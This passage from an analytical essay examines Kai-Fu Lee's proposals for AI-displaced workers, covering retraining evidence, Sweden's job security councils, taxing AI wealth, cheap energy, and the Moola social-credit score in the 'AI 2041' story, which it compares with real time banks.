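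*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey, Ni and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of training in federal programmes between 2012 and 2023, and compares trainees with similar people who got only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations exposed to AI, but by 25 percent less than for other workers. Those who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training.

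That last result should worry anyone who takes Lee's advice to train as an operator of AI tools. His essay lists data labelling, which is routine screen work, among the new jobs. However, most of the data come from before ChatGPT, and the gains were largest in the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. The gains could be much smaller in a wave of layoffs.

According to the McKinsey report that Ganglani describes, 11 million Americans may have to change occupation. If only about one in seven of them finds an easy way into a new job, that leaves more than 9 million who don't. Many of those will presumably find work eventually, but a retraining programme has to serve them, and they are harder to help than the motivated applicants in the best trials.

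### Sweden's version of Synchia

Sweden has had something like job reallocation companies since the 1970s. Its *job security councils* are non-profits, run jointly by employers and unions, that help laid-off workers. A worker gets a personal adviser, often before the job ends, and may get help with applications, a short course or money to start a business.

The councils differ from Synchia mainly in how they are funded. Every employer covered by the collective agreement pays a small percentage of its wage bill, whether or not it is laying anyone off, so no single company can choose the cheapest council or reward one for making its layoffs look good. Unions also sit on the boards, which gives workers a say in what counts as a decent placement. A company like OmegaAlliance would find it much harder to win customers under these rules.

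*Back to Work: Sweden* (OECD, 2015) found that about 85 percent of displaced Swedish workers had a new job within a year, one of the highest rates among the countries the OECD had studied. The councils are not the only reason. Sweden also has long notice periods and strong public employment services, and many of the councils' clients are well-educated office workers who would have found jobs anyway.

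The councils mostly help people move into vacancies that already exist, and they have never faced a collapse in demand for office work. A Swedish reform that took effect in 2022 made longer retraining easier by letting people in mid-career study for up to about a year on as much as 80 percent of their pay, subject to a cap. The reform combines income with training, as Lee recommended in his 2022 interview.

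### Training for a job that disappears

Lee has raised the most serious objection to retraining. At the Computer History Museum in October 2021, Parsons reports, he warned of a "training crisis" in which people learn work that is less routine, only for AI to take that as well. He thought repeated failure could drive them to depression, drugs or a retreat into virtual reality. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, a 2025 report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, makes the same objection to telling workers to learn to code, since AI may take coding jobs too.

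Suppose a retraining course costs a worker $60,000 in fees and lost wages, and the new job pays $10,000 a year more than the worker could otherwise earn. The course pays for itself after six years. If AI has a one-in-ten chance of taking the new job each year, the job will last ten years on average, and the course is still a good bet. At one in five, the average falls to five years, and the typical trainee loses money.

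So the faster AI improves, the stronger the case for short, cheap courses and for skills that are useful in many jobs. It also becomes more important to choose the right field, which is hard. Lee's 2021 advice could have led someone to train as a strategy consultant, but he has since changed his mind about strategic thinking.

His current advice is more cautious. In August 2026, according to Beijing Daily, he told people to move into fields that have little data, open-ended problems or physical work, and above all into work that depends on relationships. He named nurses, teachers and tour guides, and said people will want to buy insurance and houses in person for a long time. This is probably the best available guess, but it can't work for everyone. If millions of office workers become tour guides, there won't be enough tourists to employ them all, and wages will fall. Nursing has more room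 to grow as populations age, but in most countries the number of nurses depends on what governments and insurers are willing to pay for.

This uncertainty is a good argument for the income support that Lee's book dismissed. Nobody can reliably tell a 45-year-old bookkeeper which jobs will still exist in ten years. A guaranteed income while she retrains, and again if her new job disappears, would at least keep one wrong guess from ruining her financially.

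### Taxing AI wealth

According to Ganglani, Lee suggested on 2 December 2026 that governments tax the fortunes people make from AI and spend the money on those who lose their jobs. Lee thinks the tax would raise enough money in most countries.

Supporting only the people who lose their jobs would be far cheaper than a universal basic income. Paying $1,000 a month to the 11 million Americans in McKinsey's estimate would cost about $130 billion a year. Paying the same to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion, well over half of what the federal government collects in taxes.

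Deciding who counts as displaced is difficult. Under the American programme for workers hurt by foreign trade, investigators must establish that trade caused each layoff. Doing the same for AI would be harder, since companies cut jobs for several reasons at once. Such a programme would also give nothing to young people who never get a first job, although they seem to be the group that AI has hurt most so far. It would be simpler to help everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, as Sweden's councils do for the workers they cover.

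Lee admitted that the plan has a gap, because poor countries probably won't have any "AI tycoons to tax". If AI takes over the work of a call centre in Manila, the Philippines loses the wages, while the profits may go to a company in California that the Philippine government can hardly tax. To close the gap, rich countries would have to share the tax revenue with people who can't vote in their elections, and Lee didn't say what might persuade those countries to do it.

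## What would replace wages and money if goods were nearly free?

A tax on AI fortunes would give displaced workers money to buy what they need. In the essay after "Dreaming of Plenitude", Lee considers a future in which they would need much less money. In a passage that Gardels quotes, Lee expects food, water, clothing, shelter and energy to become almost free first, followed by transport, health care, education and entertainment as costs fall.

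### The argument for plenitude

Making almost anything takes energy, materials and labour, and Lee expects all three to become very cheap. Solar power, wind and batteries would lower the cost of energy. That would lower the cost of materials too, because refining metal and purifying water take a lot of power. Robots would do the work, and Lee told PBS that this would bring the cost of labour in manufacturing "down to near zero" and could eradicate poverty. In *飞奔的AI时代* ("The Racing Age of AI"), a speech to a Chinese AI conference, Lee (2021) said energy and material prices were very likely to fall sharply in China within about twenty years.

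But a product that costs little to make can still sell for a high price. Copying a computer program costs almost nothing, yet companies can charge for each copy because copyright stops competitors from selling the same program. In "AI 2041", Lee expects companies to keep goods scarce to protect their profits, and expects institutions that depend on scarcity to resist change. Plenitude therefore needs new economic rules as well as new machines.

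Lee's figures show how much depends on those rules. He writes that the United States threw away $218 billion worth of food in 2020, while ending hunger there would cost about $25 billion a year. The country also had more than five times as many empty houses as homeless people. Lee calls this "theoretical plenitude", and Gardels suggests that AI could make it real by matching surplus goods to the people who need them. That could work for unsold food, but an empty house usually has an owner who is waiting for a buyer or wants it for holidays, and better matching won't persuade the owner to give it away. If America already had enough food and housing in 2021, cheaper production may not end hunger and homelessness.

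### Has energy become cheaper?

Lee's claim about energy is the easiest to check because he gives figures. In a passage on Goodreads, he notes that the cost of solar energy fell by 82 percent between 2010 and 2020, and that of battery storage by 87 percent. He cites an estimate by the think tank RethinkX that $2 trillion of investment through 2030 would cut the cost of energy in the United States to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Lee says this is less than a quarter of the cost when he wrote, and he expects it to be even lower by 2041.

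American households paid about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and about 17 cents in 2025. Most of the increase was general inflation. Still, to reach 3 cents by 2030, the price would have to fall by more than 80 percent in five years, which almost certainly won't happen.

Lee's comparison probably also confuses the cost of generating electricity with the price households pay. Three cents is less than a quarter of the 2020 cost only if that cost is roughly the household price, which included the grid. According to the podcast Best Case Scenarios, electricity from an American gas plant has historically cost about 5 cents wholesale, before grid costs. If 5 of the household's 17 cents pay for generation, cutting those 5 cents to 3 would lower the price to 15 cents, and even free generation would only lower it to 12. Homes with their own panels and batteries can avoid some of the grid's costs,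 but a block of flats rarely has enough roof space.

Lee may still be right in the long run. In a model from Woodwell Climate's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power*, solar with batteries is the cheapest source of electricity from 2033 and costs only 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2050. However, the model holds fuel and running costs for fossil and nuclear plants constant, and its results depend on solar and batteries getting cheaper for decades. The white paper behind the model, Woodwell Climate (2026), also cites a forecast that electricity demand will grow by about half by 2050.

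AI is one reason for that growth. When Gardels raised the problem in 2021, Lee agreed that advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computation. He said that, optimistically, the cost of energy might fall to 10 percent of its current level over the next few decades, but that "even that may not be enough".

His forecast of occasional free power has done better. RethinkX predicted that on very sunny or windy days, once batteries were full, there would be surplus electricity at almost no cost, which it called "super power". Lee suggested using it for jobs that can wait, such as desalinating water. In November 2025, the Australian government announced that electricity retailers in several regions, including the one around Brisbane, would have to offer households at least three hours of free power in the middle of the day from July 2026. The power isn't free in the evening, when most people are at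 home, so this is still far from the Australia of Chen's story.

Materials are harder to make cheap than software. Lee's essay mentions *dematerialization*, the idea that small devices such as phones replace many bulkier products. Gardels raised the scientist Vaclav Smil's objection that each phone weighs less than it used to, but the world now has billions more of them, so their total use of materials has gone up. Lee accepted the concern and answered mainly by pointing to more efficient software and cleaner energy, neither of which reduces the amount of metal in a phone.

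### The story of Keira and Joanna

Chen sets the story in 2041, five years after the government created Project Jukurrpa in response to violent unrest among young people. Keira comes from Alice Springs and belongs to the Arrernte, an Aboriginal people. She has not found a stable job designing augmented reality, in which glasses add digital images to what the wearer sees. The project matches her as a caregiver with Joanna, who is 71, has no family, and has driven away every previous caregiver.

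Joanna wants to see the Coral Sea again before she forgets it. She offers to confirm Keira's work if Keira will take her, but Keira isn't allowed to arrange day trips and keeps making excuses. They quarrel, Keira says she is quitting, and the next morning Joanna is gone. She has removed the sensor that tracks her and taken Keira's glasses. Keira connects to the glasses and finds her beside a creek. The glasses are showing Joanna the world in the style of an Aboriginal dot painting.

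The images have brought back something Joanna had tried to forget. A genetic test for her Alzheimer's treatment had shown that she was probably descended from Torres Strait Islanders. The authorities had taken her from her parents at birth as one of the "stolen generation" of Indigenous children, whom Australia placed with white families or in institutions. An online discussion Keira started about the faults of Project Jukurrpa grows into a national movement. Parliament proposes to reform the project, and the agency in charge offers Keira a job.

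### Is the Basic Life Card a basic income?

The Basic Life Card gives every citizen who opts in a monthly allowance for food, housing, utilities, transport, health care, clothing and some entertainment. Chen mentions no means test or duty to work, so the card closely resembles a UBI. The American UBI in "The Job Savior" is repealed, but nobody in the Australian story wants to abolish the card.

The card may differ from a UBI in what people can buy with it. According to Hernandez, Lee's essay gives the card "exchange limitations", which Hernandez takes as a way to stop people from spending it on alcohol and opioids. Such limits would matter most to people with no other income, since anyone else could use the card for groceries and spend the money they saved on alcohol. Limits also can't supply the sense of purpose that Lee thinks a basic income lacks, and the real cash trials gave little reason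 to expect addiction.

Australia also differs in offering people something to do. In "The Job Savior", displaced workers get a UBI but, in the narrator's words, "little guidance from leaders on new pathways to employment". Project Jukurrpa adds community work and Moola to the allowance, and the country also runs a job reallocation programme. The two stories therefore contrast an income alone with an income plus support, and the second approach is close to what Lee recommended in 2022.

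The Australian story presents basic income more favorably than Lee does. When Keira describes her reform, she says that the card, which is the unconditional part of the project, has given people security and will stay, but that everything else needs to change.

During the quarrel, Keira shouts that for young Aboriginal people the next meal can depend on crime or on "this goddamn Moola", which shouldn't be true if the card covers food. She may be exaggerating in anger, or the allowance may be too small, but Chen doesn't say.

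### How Moola works

Moola succeeds the salary for social work that Lee proposed in 2018, but it is a score instead of money. A volunteer such as Keira wears a wristband that records what she says while she works. AI scores the work on its difficulty, its innovation, its value to the community and its culture, and how much the volunteer improves herself. The satisfaction of the person she helped counts most. She receives the Moola once that person presses "Confirm service".

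A high score makes the wristband glow in more colours. Employers can favour applicants with a lot of Moola, and the highest scorers can compete to become reserve members of a base on Mars. Chen says that Moola has "supplanted other forms of currency", but nobody in the story buys anything with it. Moola mostly affects how other people treat someone, so it works more like a school grade or a credit score than like money, which people use to pay for things, compare prices and save.

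This takes away a freedom that money gives. A Taipei Times (2024) opinion piece on whether an all-knowing AI could make money unnecessary quotes Dostoevsky's remark that "money is minted freedom". A cleaner with $50 can spend it whether or not her last client liked her. Keira has to keep in mind what her client thinks and what the wristband picks up. When Joanna talks openly about trading the confirmation for a trip to the sea, Keira hushes her because the AI might deduct points.

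### How the score goes wrong

In Chen's story, many young people treat Moola's colours as a status symbol. Some bribe the people they help, or stage conversations for the wristband. It's hard to see how better AI would fix this, because a real conversation and a well-acted one can contain the same words. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary*, Lee recognises that pursuing status can corrupt Moola just as pursuing profit feeds greed.

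Aboriginal participants also earn Moola more slowly than average, possibly because of prejudice, since other people must confirm their work. The project is meant to help unemployed people under 25 first, and Aboriginal people make up 35 percent of that group but only 5 percent of the population. A government spokesman responds to the criticism with a speech about love and justice but doesn't offer to change the scoring.

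Even a modest bias can grow if high scores lead to tasks worth more points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna and Beth are equally good and each do 20 tasks a month, worth 10 points each. Clients confirm 90 percent of Anna's tasks but only 75 percent of Beth's, so Anna earns 180 points in the first month and Beth earns 150. Now suppose that the value of each woman's tasks next month rises or falls in proportion to her score this month, and that a score of 150 leaves it unchanged.

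| Month | Value of each of Anna's tasks | Anna's points | Beth's points | Anna's points ÷ Beth's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 180 | 150 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 12 | 216 | 150 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 259 | 150 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 24.9 | 448 | 150 | 2.99 |

The ratio in month *n* is 1.2ⁿ, so after half a year Anna earns about three times as much as Beth for work of the same quality. If scores had no effect on later tasks, the ratio would stay at 1.2, and if they had a smaller effect, the gap would widen more slowly. But if an employer interviews only the top scorer, the first month's difference is enough to mean Beth won't get an interview.

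Another fault is that a lonely client has more to lose by confirming the work of a better caregiver. At the end of the story, Joanna admits that she put off confirming Keira's work because she was afraid Keira would leave once she had the Moola. Joanna withheld the reward because she liked Keira, but the AI would conclude from the missing confirmation that she didn't.

### Time banks

Real *time banks* reward similar work with a much simpler rule. Members earn one credit for each hour they spend helping someone, whatever the task, and can exchange it for an hour of help from another member. Volunteers in Japan's *fureai kippu* ("caring relationship tickets") schemes earn credits by looking after older people, which they can save for their own old age or give to parents who live far away. In the Swiss city of St. Gallen, retired people can save up to 750 hours, and the city guarantees the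 credits so that people can trust they will still be worth something years later.

Counting hours leaves less room for bias than scoring satisfaction does, because people can dispute only whether the hour took place. But it gives members no reason to do the work especially well.

Time banks have had encouraging results on a small scale. Gill Seyfang and Karen Smith's study of British time banks, *The Time of Our Lives* (2002), found that 58 percent of members had household incomes under £10,000, compared with 16 percent of ordinary volunteers, so the banks reached people whom charities often miss. But the average bank had only about 60 members, who had exchanged about 30 hours each. Judith Lasker and colleagues (2011) surveyed 160 members of a time bank connected to a hospital in Pennsylvania. Those who felt most attached to it were more likely to say their health had improved, but people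 who were getting better may have found it easier to take part.

All of these schemes worked alongside ordinary money rather than replacing wages, and many needed grants to pay a coordinator. They are good evidence that credits can get neighbours to help each other, but very little evidence that a country could organise its care for the elderly this way.

### Keira's reform

Keira wants the project to give everyone an equal chance to find out who they want to become. She wants it to recognise many more activities, from restoring Aboriginal languages with AI to designing greener cities. She also wants every step towards self-realisation to be "seen, recognized and encouraged". Her new job is to help make these goals measurable and train a smarter AI to reward them.

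This would help people like Keira, whose talents don't show up in care work, and it might make them less dependent on a single client's approval. But self-realisation is even harder to measure than good care, because a client can at least say whether a caregiver turned up, while nobody else can easily tell whether someone has grown. The AI would need more private information, and people would learn to perform whatever growth it rewarded.

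An AI that scored Joanna's progress year by year might have advised her to give up, because she spent decades on a goal that seemed impossible, and people called her the saviour of the Great Barrier Reef only much later. An AI that asked the protesters she met in 2004 how satisfied they were might have given her the same advice. She had travelled to an island near the reef to ask them to leave, because they were endangering its ecosystem, and they shouted her down.

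The government could carry out the better half of Keira's plan without any score, by paying for courses, studios and laboratory time for anyone who wanted them and letting people judge their own progress. Places would still be limited, and someone would have to choose who got them, but rejected applicants could apply again and would have no low score for employers to see.

### What stays scarce

The Australia of the story is rich, but it can't give everyone what they want. Joanna has to wait so long for gene therapy that Keira fears it will come too late. Only some residents of the retirement village qualify for a full-time caregiver. Unemployment is 12 percent. That would hardly matter if work were truly optional, but Keira works unpaid for an augmented reality company in the hope of getting a job.

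Land is the most obvious limit. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* points out that homes in central New York or Tokyo won't become plentiful just because construction gets cheaper. Robots could build Joanna's house for almost nothing, but there still wouldn't be room for everyone to live near the beach. In the story, Australia has also attracted millions of immigrants, mostly wealthy people who want to retire there, and they would bid up the price of the best places. A basic allowance that covers rent in one suburb might not cover it in another, so people would still need prices and something to pay with.

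Human attention may become more valuable as machines get better. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* cites a coffee chain that is hiring more baristas and reversing some of its automation because customers like the hospitality. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) points to the record 159 million fans who went to Live Nation's shows in 2025. That figure fits the argument but doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because concerts were becoming more popular and more expensive well before AI could write songs.

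Status can't become plentiful, because one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls. A bright wristband impresses people only while most wristbands are dimmer. If the government gave everyone the top Moola score, employers would have to find another way to choose between applicants.

### Work and personal worth

Lee wants people to stop judging themselves and each other by their pay. In *We Are Here To Create*, Lee (2018) argued that if machines can do repetitive tasks, those tasks "can't be what makes us humans". In an interview that NAB Amplify describes, he said that society shouldn't be "obsessed with making sure everyone contributes economically". He suggested that people taking care of each other may be what society needs most.

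The economist John Maynard Keynes had a similar worry in 1930. As O'Reilly recounts, much of Keynes's essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" is about what people would do with their time once they no longer had to struggle for a living. Keynes thought his grandchildren's generation might work fifteen hours a week. Rich countries have since become several times richer, but most full-time employees still work more than twice that. Some need the money for housing, some want a better life than their parents had, and some like their jobs. Cheap basic goods alone probably won't make work optional for most of them.

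Lee is right that care deserves more respect, but Moola is a strange way to show it. He told an audience at Columbia University that the world economy would have to change to "adequately compensate" compassionate and creative work, according to Columbia Engineering's *Kai-Fu Lee on How to Weather the Economic Impact of AI*. In the story, people aged 65 and over make up 35 percent of the population, so caregivers are among the workers Australia needs most. Keira lives with her patient, tests her memory and worries about her safety, but receives no wage. A salary would have reduced unemployment and let her save for a home of her own. Keira doesn't seem to think she has been properly employed either, because when the government finally hires her, she tells Joanna that she has "always wanted a real job".
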